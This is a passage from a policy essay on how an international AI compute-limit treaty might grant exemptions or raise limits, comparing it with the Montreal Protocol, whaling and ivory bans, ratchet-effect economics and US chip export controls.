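The missing tests would matter for all three of the draft's examples. Medical technology most resembles inhalers, and some medical models would pass a strict test of need, but others would only make billing cheaper. Self-driving vehicles are harder to judge. A government could argue that they save lives on the road, but it could also be protecting its car industry, which is closer to the market disruption that justified exemptions for methyl bromide.

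Testing an existing model takes little or no training, so safety evaluators would need more than 10^24 FLOP mainly to build a larger model and find out whether it was dangerous. Under an alternatives test, they would have to explain why experiments on smaller models could not answer that question.

An alternatives test for compute could follow the ozone one closely. For the hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the technical body could first ask whether a model from before the treaty already meets their need, which corresponds to the ozone rule on existing stocks. It could then ask whether the hospitals could adapt such a model within the 10^23 FLOP allowance for post-training, or train a narrower one below 10^24 FLOP. It would recommend an exemption only if all of these options fell short, and the exemption would cover one run of a stated size.

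The amount would also need a fresh estimate just before the council voted. If the hospitals applied nine months ahead, as governments must for CFCs, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would reduce the compute they needed from 5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the time of the decision. A sixfold gain would reduce it to 1.3 × 10^24. If the cap stayed the same, the run would become legal without an exemption after about 18 months at the slower rate or 11 months at the faster one. If the council granted the original request in full, it could give the hospitals two to four times the compute they needed. The excess would be smaller if the treaty's limits on research slowed algorithmic progress.

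Without an expiry date, a carve-out would resemble the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide more than the inhaler exemption. The presumption of approval is the most likely to last, because its users would not have to justify it again. Under the draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is already considered approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. Under the ozone rules, the ban stays in place if there is no response.

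The draft is meant as an illustration and leaves many details to annexes, so a real treaty need not have these gaps. A short clause could limit a carve-out to a single run within twelve months, for a named purpose and up to a stated number of FLOP, and require a new application for any later run. As with methyl bromide, it could also require the applicant to fund research into doing the same job with less compute.

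### An exemption for one consortium

An exemption can also apply to an institution instead of a use. In a 2023 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a global moratorium on training models above a compute threshold, with a single international laboratory exempt. They suggested setting the threshold at 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and forbid them to work on similar projects after they left.

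MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs it could prove safe, rather than build the largest model it could. It would expand those abilities slowly if it succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if it failed. Its early products would be narrow scientific systems, such as ones for medical research, and member states would share the benefits.

The consortium would meet almost none of the conditions in Decision IV/25. Nobody would nominate a particular training run or have to show that the world needed it, and the exemption would have no end date. The assessor would not be independent either. In *Taking control*, MAGIC also enforces the compute cap on everyone else, and it may build more powerful systems once its own researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence of safety. The ozone parties separated these roles, with governments nominating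 uses, TEAP assessing them and all the parties deciding.

Some critics reject any exemption above the cap. They argue that if the cap is so low that runs somewhat above it are certainly safe, governments will want to exceed it for important projects of their own and will resent the consortium's monopoly. If it is so high that nobody can be sure such runs are safe, the consortium cannot be sure either, because guards and isolated networks do not make an uncontrollable system controllable. They add that people may accept a ban that applies to everyone more readily than a rule that reserves the technology for a chosen group. Scher and colleagues also doubt that an official body would do better than a company, since nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

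This reasoning is strong against a consortium that builds superintelligence, but it assumes that the danger of a run depends only on its size, when it also depends on the precautions taken. MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately cautious, so there is probably a range above it in which a laboratory could work safely only if it took precautions. A laboratory without competitors would also have less reason to hurry. But nobody knows where this range ends, and MAGIC's researchers would be under pressure to conclude that a model slightly larger than their last was still within it.

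Hausenloy and colleagues identify a further problem. MAGIC might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models of today's opaque kind. If those methods leaked, outsiders could apply them to their largest models and make them much more capable. The exemption would then, in effect, loosen the limit for everyone else. The exemption for CFC inhalers carried no such risk, because making inhalers did not help manufacturers improve other CFC products, such as refrigerators. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before MAGIC shares it, even with scientists from member states, and lowering the threshold over time.

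### Where the ozone comparison breaks down

An exempted tonne of CFCs does limited damage, and the damage adds up predictably. If TEAP had overestimated the need for 2010 by 10%, the parties would have authorised about 250 tonnes too many, a small share of what they allowed over twenty years, and they could have granted less the next year. An exempted training run, by contrast, might do no harm or might produce the system the treaty exists to prevent.

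Suppose the treaty body expects to grant 100 exemptions over the life of the treaty, and the states will accept at most a 1% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If the risks are equal and independent, each exempted training run must have a risk below about 0.01%. It would be very hard to show this for a general-purpose model before it was trained. It may be easier for a model that learns only from driving footage and controls only a car, because such a model would have few ways to threaten humanity. The ozone procedure therefore suits narrow models better than general ones, regardless of how much compute is used to train them.

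The Protocol's emergency rule would be a poor model for the same reason. *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency simply by notifying the Ozone Secretariat, and experts review the case afterwards. Mistakenly allowing 20 tonnes is tolerable, but a review after an emergency training run would come too late if the model was dangerous. The treaty body would therefore have to finish its review before the run began, however urgent the need.

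Another difficulty is that some uses of AI may have no safe substitute. Inhaler makers could replace CFCs with other propellants or with dry powder, and patients got the same medicine. For a narrow AI task, a smaller specialised model may be a true substitute. But a compute limit exists to prevent certain general abilities, and any method that delivers them with less compute is as dangerous as the large run it replaces. A treaty body that kept lowering the cap as algorithms improved would be deliberately keeping those abilities out of reach. An applicant who needed them could truthfully say every year that no alternative had appeared, and the exemption might never end. For such applicants, the lack of an alternative should not count in favour of an exemption.

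An expiry date would also be less effective for AI than it was for CFCs, because a trained model outlasts the permission to train it and copies of it can spread. When the inhaler exemption ended, so did the supply of new CFCs, and those already in the atmosphere last for decades but do not multiply. An AI exemption would need a second set of rules for the model itself, such as requiring that it stay in a monitored data centre and that its owner delete it if the council does not renew the exemption. The book's draft obliges states to give the agency copies of models from monitored runs on request. If the same rule applied to exempted runs, inspectors could test the models more easily, but the agency would have to guard its copies as closely as the developers guard theirs.

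## What happened when whaling and ivory bans could be loosened

The parties to the Montreal Protocol seldom faced a strong case for loosening their limits. The parties to two wildlife treaties did, because some of them wanted to resume commercial whaling or the ivory trade. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) set commercial catch limits at zero in the 1980s and has never raised them, although its scientists worked out how to set safe limits. The parties to CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, banned the ivory trade and later allowed two sales. Researchers disagree about whether the second sale led to more poaching.

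### A zero limit with a promised review

The whaling convention of 1946 aims both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. Its catch limits are in a Schedule, which the members can amend with three quarters of the votes cast. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which then had 14 members, preferred to manage whales stock by stock, according to the journal editorial *Whither Whaling?*. In 1982 the 37 members at its annual meeting voted for a halt, because management had run into problems and nobody was sure how many whales were left.

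The halt on commercial whaling is in paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets out the rule that commercial catch limits for the 1986 coastal season "and thereafter shall be zero". The Commission also had to keep the rule under review and, by 1990 at the latest, assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

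The members had therefore promised to consider higher limits, but not to adopt any. Lifting the halt would take three quarters of the votes, the same share it took to impose it. Lifting it was hard because the zero limit had no end date and would continue if the members could not agree.

### Why the catch-limit method did not lead to catches

The Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) developed a Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from surveys of whale numbers and records of past catches. The IWC accepted a draft specification in 1992 (*Resolution 1994-5*, 1994) and endorsed the procedure in 1994.

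It had also agreed that whaling could not resume until there was an inspection and observation scheme to ensure that whalers kept to the limits, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. This was reasonable, since illegal and unreported whaling had seriously threatened several species. But in 2004 the members were still working on the scheme, and the International Whaling Commission's *2004 Annual Meeting Sorrento, Italy* (2004) confirms that they would not consider limits above zero until they had finished. In 2007 they recognised that the talks had reached an impasse. A government that opposed all commercial whaling had little reason to help complete a scheme that would lead to a vote on resuming it.

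In 2018 Japan proposed setting catch limits for whale stocks that the scientists considered healthy, and letting a simple majority make future changes to the Schedule. IISD, an institute that covers environmental negotiations, reports in *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) that when supporters complained that the IWC had set no commercial limits, New Zealand's delegate replied that it had set them at zero. The meeting voted on three proposals that needed a three-quarters majority.

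| Proposal in 2018 | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flexible quotas for Indigenous subsistence hunters | 58 | 7 | 49 | Passed |
| A whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 39 | 25 | 48 | Failed |
| Japan's package | 27 | 41 | 51 | Failed |

Japan's package did not win even a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule did not decide its outcome. The rule did stop a majority from creating the sanctuary, which shows that it can also block stricter protection. The proposal that passed was a narrow loosening. It lets hunters in four countries carry unused quota forward. It also renews their quotas every six years without a new vote, provided that the scientists see no harm to the stock, so deadlock no longer makes these quotas lapse.

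Many opponents of Japan's package objected to any commercial whaling, so better estimates of whale numbers would not have changed their minds. A compute treaty could face the same problem. If some members think that humanity should never build superintelligence and others want only to postpone it, they may agree on a limit and even on how to test models, but still disagree about what should happen when a model passes. The treaty would have to settle that question before anyone ran the tests.

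### Objection, reservation and exit

An IWC member that objects in time to a change in the Schedule does not have to follow it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, though Japan later withdrew its objection. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, according to the *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013). Iceland, which had not objected, left the IWC in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium, and resumed whaling in 2006.

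Japan kept catching whales under permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the aims of its Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales it took. Japan also asked repeatedly for a small commercial or community catch near its coast. The members voted down an interim allocation of 50 minke whales by 14 to 9 in the early 1990s, and later rejected requests for 150 a year. A broader compromise failed in 2010. Japan had agreed to reduce its quota from 935 whales to 200 over ten years, but other members wanted an end date for its Antarctic whaling.

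Three months after the 2018 vote, Japan announced that it would leave the IWC. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the IWC had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite its obligation to do so by 1990. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan then resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and promised to set its catches by the method that the IWC had endorsed but never used. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists limits calculated in this way for fin whales in 2024 and for sei and Bryde's whales in 2025.

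The zero limit is forty years old in 2026. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, a summary by the American fisheries agency, lists the moratorium as still in place, with Norway and Iceland whaling outside it. Supporters of whaling tried in 2022 to reopen talks on lifting the moratorium. At a later meeting, West and Central African countries and Antigua and Barbuda led another attempt, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. Members instead adopted a European Union resolution to strengthen the ban.

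### Whether the ban held or drove members out

The moratorium can be read as a success for limits that are hard to raise, since forty years of pressure did not change it. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. From 1986 to August 2024, Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed about 44,000, or about 1,150 a year, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by the campaign group EIA. These catches were made under objections, reservations and research permits, and, after Japan left the IWC, outside it. The comparison somewhat overstates the moratorium's effect, because the IWC had already cut catches in the 1970s and some stocks had too few whales left to hunt.

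On the other reading, members left because the procedure for raising the limit never produced a higher one. Japan's own explanation supports this, but a government that leaves a treaty is likely to blame the treaty. The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, argued that the IWC's dysfunction was a pretext and that Japan had its own reasons to give up research whaling, including its cost. Both explanations may be partly right. The promised review probably made matters worse, because it let Japan complain about a broken promise that a lower-only treaty would not have made.

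The two readings are compatible. The limit could stay at zero for so long partly because the countries that most wanted to hunt whales did not have to obey it. Norway could hunt whales without giving up its membership, and Iceland eventually found a way to do the same.

A compute treaty would have to bind every major developer, with no opt-outs, because a single violation could be catastrophic. Members that could not opt out would push harder to raise the limit, or would leave the treaty. The whaling record shows that a limit can resist pressure when dissenters can opt out, but it is much weaker evidence that a limit binding them would do the same.

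### How CITES came to allow ivory sales

CITES sorts species into appendices. Appendix I bans international commercial trade, while Appendix II allows it under permit. The parties can move a species, or one country's population of it, between appendices by a two-thirds vote. They put all African elephants on Appendix I in 1989. They moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II in 1997, and South Africa's in 2000. These countries had healthy herds and stockpiles of ivory, much of it from elephants that had died naturally.

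The looser listing allowed ivory sales only under conditions set by the parties, who approved two sales from government stocks. Japan bought about 50 tonnes in 1999. In 2008 China bought 62 tonnes and Japan bought 45. Supporters hoped that legal ivory would take customers away from poachers, while opponents feared that it would attract new customers.

Nobody had collected enough data on poaching before the first sale to measure the sale's effect properly. In *The Effects of One‐Off Ivory Sales on Elephant Mortality*, Bulte, Damania and Kooten (2007) looked at elephant deaths in Zimbabwe and Kenya. They found some sign of extra killing locally, but thought the effect small and probably short-lived, and favoured further experiments. Meanwhile, CITES set up Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), a programme in which field staff record the carcasses they find and judge how each animal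 died. By the second sale, MIKE had several years of records for comparison.

### The estimated jump in poaching

*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) used those records to test the effect of the 2008 sale. It measured the share of dead elephants that poachers had killed. If staff find 10 carcasses at a site and poachers killed 4 of the animals, the share is 0.4. Using a share helps correct for changes in herd size and in how hard staff search.

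Hsiang and Sekar used 562 yearly observations from 77 sites in 38 African and Asian countries, covering 2003 to 2013. They compared each site with its own average and looked for a sudden break in 2008, when CITES approved China as a buyer. Poaching's average share of elephant deaths was 0.34 before the break, and they estimated that it jumped by 0.13, to 0.47. An increase of that size takes the number of poached elephants for each one that dies in another way from 0.52 to 0.89, a rise of 72%. Natural deaths were slightly lower in 2008, and after allowing for this they put the rise in poaching at about 66%.

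The estimate is imprecise. Given the reported standard error, the jump in the share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.23, which corresponds to a rise in poaching of roughly 10% to 160%. Ivory seizures in African countries also rose by about 71% from 2009, though that may be because customs officers were searching harder.

Hsiang and Sekar give two reasons why the jump occurred even though legal ivory was meant to draw customers away from smugglers. Legal ivory may create new demand by making it respectable to buy ivory, and it can also hide illegal ivory. Chinese carvings above trinket size needed a photo identity card, but the photographs were tiny and many carvings looked alike. Dealers sold legal carvings without their cards and used the cards to pass off smuggled ones as legal. Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less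 risk* (2016) calls this "masquerading".

Their model shows when these effects win. Let s be the extra ivory that poachers supply when the black-market price rises by one unit, and d the amount by which buyers reduce their demand. Suppose that each legal tonne creates m tonnes of new demand for illegal ivory and lets smugglers supply k tonnes more at any given price. Selling Q legal tonnes then changes the illegal trade by

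Q × (ms + kd − s) / (s + d).

Poaching falls if m and k are both zero and rises if m + kd/s is greater than 1. Without any masquerading (k = 0), poaching would rise only if each legal tonne created more than a tonne of new illegal demand, which seems unlikely. In this model, Q changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so a smaller sale would still have done harm, but less of it.

### The dispute over the jump

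CITES's technical advisers on elephant monitoring rejected the study. In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), they pointed out that poaching had been rising since 2006 and that the financial crisis and cheaper shipping might also have affected it. Their main objection was that Hsiang and Sekar had given a site with two carcasses as much weight as a site with two hundred. When the advisers accounted for the number of carcasses found each year, they saw a steady rise in poaching and no jump.

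Do, Levchenko and Ma reached a similar conclusion in a World Bank blog post, *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* They found the jump only at small sites, whereas seven large sites accounted for just over half of all poached elephants in the data. A single carcass can greatly change the result at a small site. Changing the recorded cause of death for seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. They also found no marked change in ivory prices that year in Africa or China.

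Hsiang and Sekar replied in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species* that weighting by each year's carcass count biases the result, because years with more poaching produce more carcasses and so get more weight. When they gave each site a fixed weight based on its average count, the jump was 0.128, almost the same as the original 0.129. They also said that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and that sales of gold and jewellery in China showed no similar break. They rejected the World Bank blog's analysis too. Development Impact's *Weekly links September 30* quotes them as blaming "statistical, coding, and inferential errors" and saying that the jump also appears at sites with many carcasses.

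The reply on weighting is good, but the price evidence is harder to answer. *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a 1% rise in price increases the supply of illegal ivory by only 0.4%. At that rate, new demand alone would have to raise prices about 3.5-fold to increase poaching by 66%. Hsiang and Sekar's model allows for flat prices, because passing illegal ivory off as legal lowers smugglers' costs, which can offset the effect of new demand on prices. But the identity cards made selling easier in China. To increase poaching, some of that benefit would have had to reach poachers in Africa, presumably as a better price, and the African price data show no clear change either.

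The timing raises another doubt. CITES approved China in July 2008. If poaching continued at its old rate until then, a 66% rise over the whole year means it ran at about 2.3 times the old rate in the second half. Poaching should then have been much higher in 2009 than in 2008, yet Hsiang and Sekar's fitted line rises only slightly after 2008. Poachers may have anticipated the decision, since CITES officials had visited China in March and reported favourably. Monthly records could help settle this, but CITES did not release them, citing its agreements with the countries that collect them.

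The study therefore gives a reason to worry about partial relaxation, but it does not prove that the sale caused the rise. The critics have not shown that the sale was harmless, because an effect well below 66% would be hard to distinguish from an existing upward trend.

### Signals and cover in a compute treaty

A partial relaxation may also change what people expect. *Why we should burn the ivory*, an opinion piece from the Conservation Action Trust, argues that the 2008 sale led the market to believe ivory was acceptable again, and that governments should burn their stockpiles to show that no more will reach the market. But the sale did not lead to another relaxation. The parties had coupled it with a nine-year bar on new proposals from the four selling countries, and in 2010 they refused requests from Tanzania and Zambia. Some observers blamed the poaching on the bar, because it led traders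 to expect that legal ivory would stay scarce.

A first exemption under a compute treaty could raise similar hopes, and developers might keep chips idle while they waited for another. Stating in advance when the treaty body will next consider exemptions would limit this speculation, though the ivory case suggests that some would continue.

The danger of hiding illegal supply applies more directly to AI. Suppose the hospitals that want a diagnostic model get their exemption. Inspectors would expect the hospitals' chips to be busy for weeks, and the operator could use some of that time to train a general model. It could also pass off a model trained in secret as a version of the permitted one. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the permitted model, which is much harder to reuse than a blurry photograph. But even slight further training changes the fingerprint, so the hospitals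 would have to register every update.

Raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP for everyone would create less cover of this kind than an exemption would, because inspectors would still only need to check the size of a run, not its purpose. However, it would also permit many more large runs.

### What can be counted

Whale surveys and elephant carcass records have errors, but they measure things that both sides agree are relevant. Scientists can use new surveys to check whether a whale stock has recovered and recalculate its catch limit. AI safety has no agreed measure that a treaty body could put into a similar formula for compute limits.

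The two wildlife cases also suggest that counting does not settle every dispute. The IWC's members had endorsed a method but still disagreed about whether to hunt. The ivory researchers used the same carcass records but disagreed about whether poaching had risen sharply. A compute treaty could face both kinds of disagreement, with poorer data.

A treaty body could count violations, such as undeclared chip clusters and runs that exceed their permits. CITES had no good baseline in 1999 and only yearly public figures in 2008. A treaty body could do better by recording violations for several years before its first exemption and publishing monthly totals. It could also start exemptions in different countries at different times, so that researchers could compare countries with and without them. This would show whether exemptions encouraged cheating, but not whether the exempted models were safe.

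## How each rule changes what states and developers do

A treaty body can count undeclared chip clusters, but it depends on developers for much of what it needs to know about algorithms and safety. What developers tell the body will depend on what it can do with the information. The rule for changing limits also affects how many chips developers hold in reserve and whether states stay in the treaty.

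| Choice | Lower-only authority | Two-way authority | Asymmetric procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing an efficiency gain | Leads to a cut, so hiding pays | The same, unless the treaty rewards disclosure | The same, and the cut comes faster |
| Producing safety evidence | Helps only to prevent a cut or win an amendment | Can win a higher limit, so misleading evidence can pay too | Pays only if the evidence persuades nearly everyone |
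| Keeping idle chips and staff | Little reason, unless an amendment or a collapse seems near | Good reason if a raise could come at any time | Good reason shortly before a planned review |
| Staying in the treaty | A state that finds the limit too strict needs an amendment | That state can ask for a raise, but a cautious state may leave if it gets one | That state can ask, but may leave after repeated refusals |

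### Why a developer would hide a better method

Suppose a developer training at the 10^24 FLOP cap finds a method that gets the same capability from a third of the compute. If it keeps the method secret, it can build models that used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it tells the treaty body, the body will cut the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to hold capability constant, and the developer's models will be no more capable than before.

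Economists know this problem from central planning, where a factory that beat its target got a harder one the next year. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed how an enterprise weighs today's bonus against tomorrow's target. In a simple version, the enterprise earns a bonus b for each unit above its target, the planner adds a share λ of any excess to the next target, and the enterprise discounts the future at a rate r. An extra unit is then worth only

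b × r / (r + λ).

If r is 10% a year and λ is 0.5, the enterprise keeps 17% of the bonus. If a treaty body fully offsets an efficiency gain at its next yearly review, λ is 1. The developer then benefits for one year and keeps about 9% of what the method would otherwise have been worth.

Weitzman assumed that the planner announces a rule for revising targets and keeps to it. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) drops that assumption because real planners seldom bind themselves. In its model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods without knowing whether the firm's productivity is high or low. A productive firm earns more in the second period if the planner still thinks it may be unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less in the first. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to pay more for output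 than would be best if there were only one period. A treaty body that cannot promise to ignore what developers reveal would likewise have to pay them to reveal it.

### What hiding pays

The size of the temptation depends on the chance of getting caught. Let the secret method be worth 10 units a year for five years, and suppose that revealing it brings an immediate cut and so pays nothing. At the end of each year, inspectors discover the secret with probability q. The gain then stops and the developer pays a penalty F. The expected payoff of hiding is

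(10/q − F) × (1 − (1 − q)^5),

or simply 50 if there is no chance of detection.

| Yearly chance of detection | No penalty | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 27.7 | −13.9 | −55.5 |

Detection without a penalty is not enough to deter hiding, because the developer keeps what it gained before the inspectors found out. The developer expects to lose by hiding only if the penalty exceeds 10/q, where 10 is the yearly gain from hiding and q is the chance of detection. That threshold equals ten years of gains at a 10% chance of detection and a little over three years at 30%.

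Inspectors could detect a hidden method by testing a model and finding it too capable for its declared compute. Scher and colleagues would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their restrictions on research. Both approaches would work better against a method that a whole team uses in a released model than against one that three people know about.

None of this depends on whether the body can also raise limits. A two-way body would respond to the disclosure with the same cut, so the motive to hide remains unless the treaty rewards disclosure. Only a two-way body could reward it with permission to exceed the new cap, but that would allow the stronger model the cut was meant to prevent. A payment would be safer, and in the example it would have to be 50 units with no chance of detection, or about 21 with a 10% chance and a penalty of 50.

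A developer that cares mostly about its lead loses less by revealing the method. If it hides the method, it can reach three times a rival's effective compute. If it reveals the method in confidence and the cap falls to a third for everyone, its effective compute returns to its old level and the rival's drops to a third of that, so the ratio is still three to one. The developer loses its lead only if the method leaks. Developers may therefore reveal more to a body that can keep secrets than to one that publishes what it learns, as Plan A would require.

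A treaty could also weaken the link between a developer's disclosure and the next cut. If the body based the cap on the geometric average of the gains that ten developers report, one threefold gain would lower the cap by about 10% instead of 67%. A schedule of cuts fixed in advance would remove the link. Under either approach, however, the most efficient developer could build models well above the level that the cap was meant to hold. Kaplan's figures on algorithmic progress at Anthropic came out when no treaty limit depended on them, and a company might disclose less if one did.

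### Laboratory tests of the ratchet effect

In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), David Cooper, John Kagel, Wei Lo and Qing Liang Gu tested the effect in China with students and with managers who had dealt with real planners. Participants playing productive firms learned only gradually to pose as unproductive ones. Higher pay made them act strategically sooner. Describing the game in terms of planners and enterprises, instead of in neutral language, made the managers considerably more strategic but made little difference to the students. Companies with experienced legal and policy staff would probably learn even faster.

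In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval tested whether competition would weaken the effect. Participants acted as firms and workers over two periods. If a worker's early choices revealed high ability, the firm could offer worse terms later, since the two could not sign a binding contract for both periods. In the baseline, the firm and worker could deal only with each other. In the other versions, either firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs before the second period.

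The ratchet effect was substantial in the baseline, and competition nearly eliminated it whether the market favoured firms or workers. When firms compete, a worker known to have high ability can find a better offer. A worker who hides ability may lose the job when workers compete.

A developer under a worldwide treaty is like the experiment's baseline worker, because it deals with only one treaty body and has no outside offer. An outside offer would mean letting it move to a country without limits, which would defeat the treaty. Making developers compete with each other is more practical. If the body awarded a few approved research contracts each year to the developers with the best disclosures, those that stayed silent would miss out. The experiment supports this only loosely, because its participants risked a day's earnings, while a real developer might be hiding a method worth billions.

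### Limits that firms believe in

CFC manufacturers had some reason to hide their progress too, since a working substitute would have helped governments demand a faster phase-out. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether they did. The study uses American patents and scientific articles to compare 14 candidate substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone.

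After the Montreal Protocol, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to that group, and articles by about 500%. A different method, which uses a comparison group weighted to match the substitutes' earlier record, gives smaller increases of 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but under both methods the Protocol led to much more research.

Patent applications climbed gradually after governments signed in 1987, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If firms had been holding back finished inventions, applications should have jumped immediately, so Dugoua concludes that there is little sign of hidden breakthroughs. Chemical secrets were hard to keep and a rival could patent first, which fits the laboratory finding about competition. A firm that disclosed a substitute could also sell it, and each cut in CFCs enlarged the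 market.

Licensing could give AI developers a similar reward. After a cut to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, developers without the method that makes training three times as efficient would be held to a third of the former compute limit, and they would pay to use the method. But each licence would spread it, and under the MIRI draft nobody checks which methods people use below 10^22 FLOP.

The ozone record also suggests that developers can take cuts seriously even when the treaty body has the power to raise limits. Some manufacturers began research on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. They resumed when they believed limits were coming, although the parties to the Protocol could vote to loosen its limits throughout this period. Dugoua attributes the treaty's force to its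 restrictions on trade with countries outside it.

A credible compute limit would also encourage research, including some that undermines the limit. Developers short of compute would look for better algorithms, which let them do more with the compute they are allowed. If the cap raised efficiency growth from threefold to fourfold a year, the body would have to cut the cap 64-fold over three years, instead of 27-fold, to offset the gains. Tightening limits without restricting research on algorithms could therefore make the body's task harder.

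### When safety evidence can raise a limit

Under lower-only authority, a developer has a reason not to study the dangers of its own models. If it finds a danger, the body may cut the limit, and if it finds none, the limit stays the same. Finding no danger helps the developer only when it might prevent a cut that the body is already considering. The body would therefore have to run the tests itself or require developers to run them.

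If proof of safety can lead to a higher limit, developers have a reason to fund safety research, but also to lobby and to report only favourable results. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, a developer that runs ten independent versions of the test and reports the best result has about a 40% chance of getting a pass. Requiring developers to register each test before running it and to publish every result would remove much of this advantage.

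A hard procedure for raising limits discourages weak cases more than strong ones. The panel of nine experts who each misjudge the danger 30% of the time illustrates this. In the last row of the table, a developer has presented its evidence so selectively that each expert is wrong half the time.

| What the developer submits | Approval if five votes suffice | Approval if seven are needed |
|---|---|---|
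| Fair evidence about a safe system | 90% | 46% |
| Fair evidence about an unsafe system | 10% | 0.4% |
| Selective evidence about an unsafe system | 50% | 9% |

Suppose a higher limit is worth 100 units to the developer. Submitting an unsafe system with fair evidence is then worth about 10 units under the five-vote rule and less than half a unit under the seven-vote rule, so a submission that costs 5 units is worthwhile only under the five-vote rule. With selective evidence, the attempt is worth 9 units even under the seven-vote rule. A supermajority therefore helps much less when the developer controls what the experts see. The seven-vote rule also nearly halves the return on honest research, because it lowers a sound safety study's chance of approval from 90% to 46%. A developer who would spend 60 units on the study under the five-vote rule would not do so under the seven-vote rule.

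Raising the limit for everyone also rewards developers who did none of the safety research that justified the raise. If a raise is worth 100 units to an industry of five equal companies, each gets 20, and none of them will pay alone for a study that costs 30. Exempting only the company that did the study would solve this, but would give that company the strongest reason to bias its results. Shared funding of safety research, with results open to all members, would avoid both problems, although governments would have to collect the money.

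### Chips and staff kept in reserve

A developer that expects a higher limit may keep more chips and researchers than it needs, so that it can start a large run before its rivals do. If keeping them costs 5 units a year and being first after a raise is worth 50, doing so is worthwhile when the chance of a raise exceeds 10% a year. The chance might well be that high every year if the treaty body can raise limits as well as lower them. If it can only lower them, a raise would require an amendment, and many developers would sell the extra chips or let the extra staff go.

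The MIRI draft lets people go on using existing models, so a company could serve customers with the chips it was holding in reserve for later training, and waiting would cost it little. A lower-only rule might therefore reduce the world's stock of chips much less than it reduces training, and those chips would still be there if the treaty collapsed.

A delay between the decision to raise a limit and the date it takes effect would reduce the advantage of already having spare chips. With a year's notice, a company without them would have time to build a data centre before anyone was allowed to use the higher limit, if it could buy the chips. Skilled researchers are harder to replace than chips. If they moved to other fields under a lower-only rule, fewer people would press for an amendment, but fewer would also be able to build or judge a safety case.

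### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, the United States has used its discretion to tighten or loosen limits on selling AI chips to China. Although these limits apply to hardware rather than training runs, and one government imposes them on a rival, they show how companies and officials behave when billions of dollars depend on a limit that officials can change.

| Date | Change | Direction | Main reasons |
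|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for chips at the level of Nvidia's A100 | Tighter | Security |
| October 2023 | Rule extended to the A800 and H800 | Tighter | Security |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | Tighter | Security |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Diplomatic and commercial |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Looser | Mainly commercial |
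| December 2026 | Bill to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, not yet law | Tighter | Security |

The 2022 rule covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar modification of the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

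In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition and added one for performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a performance score of about 2,400 but more memory bandwidth than the H100. That bandwidth made it good at running trained models. Each time, Nvidia reduced the capabilities the rule measured and kept as much as it could of the others. A limit on total FLOP has no second condition to design around, but developers could still exploit the counting rules or improve their algorithms.

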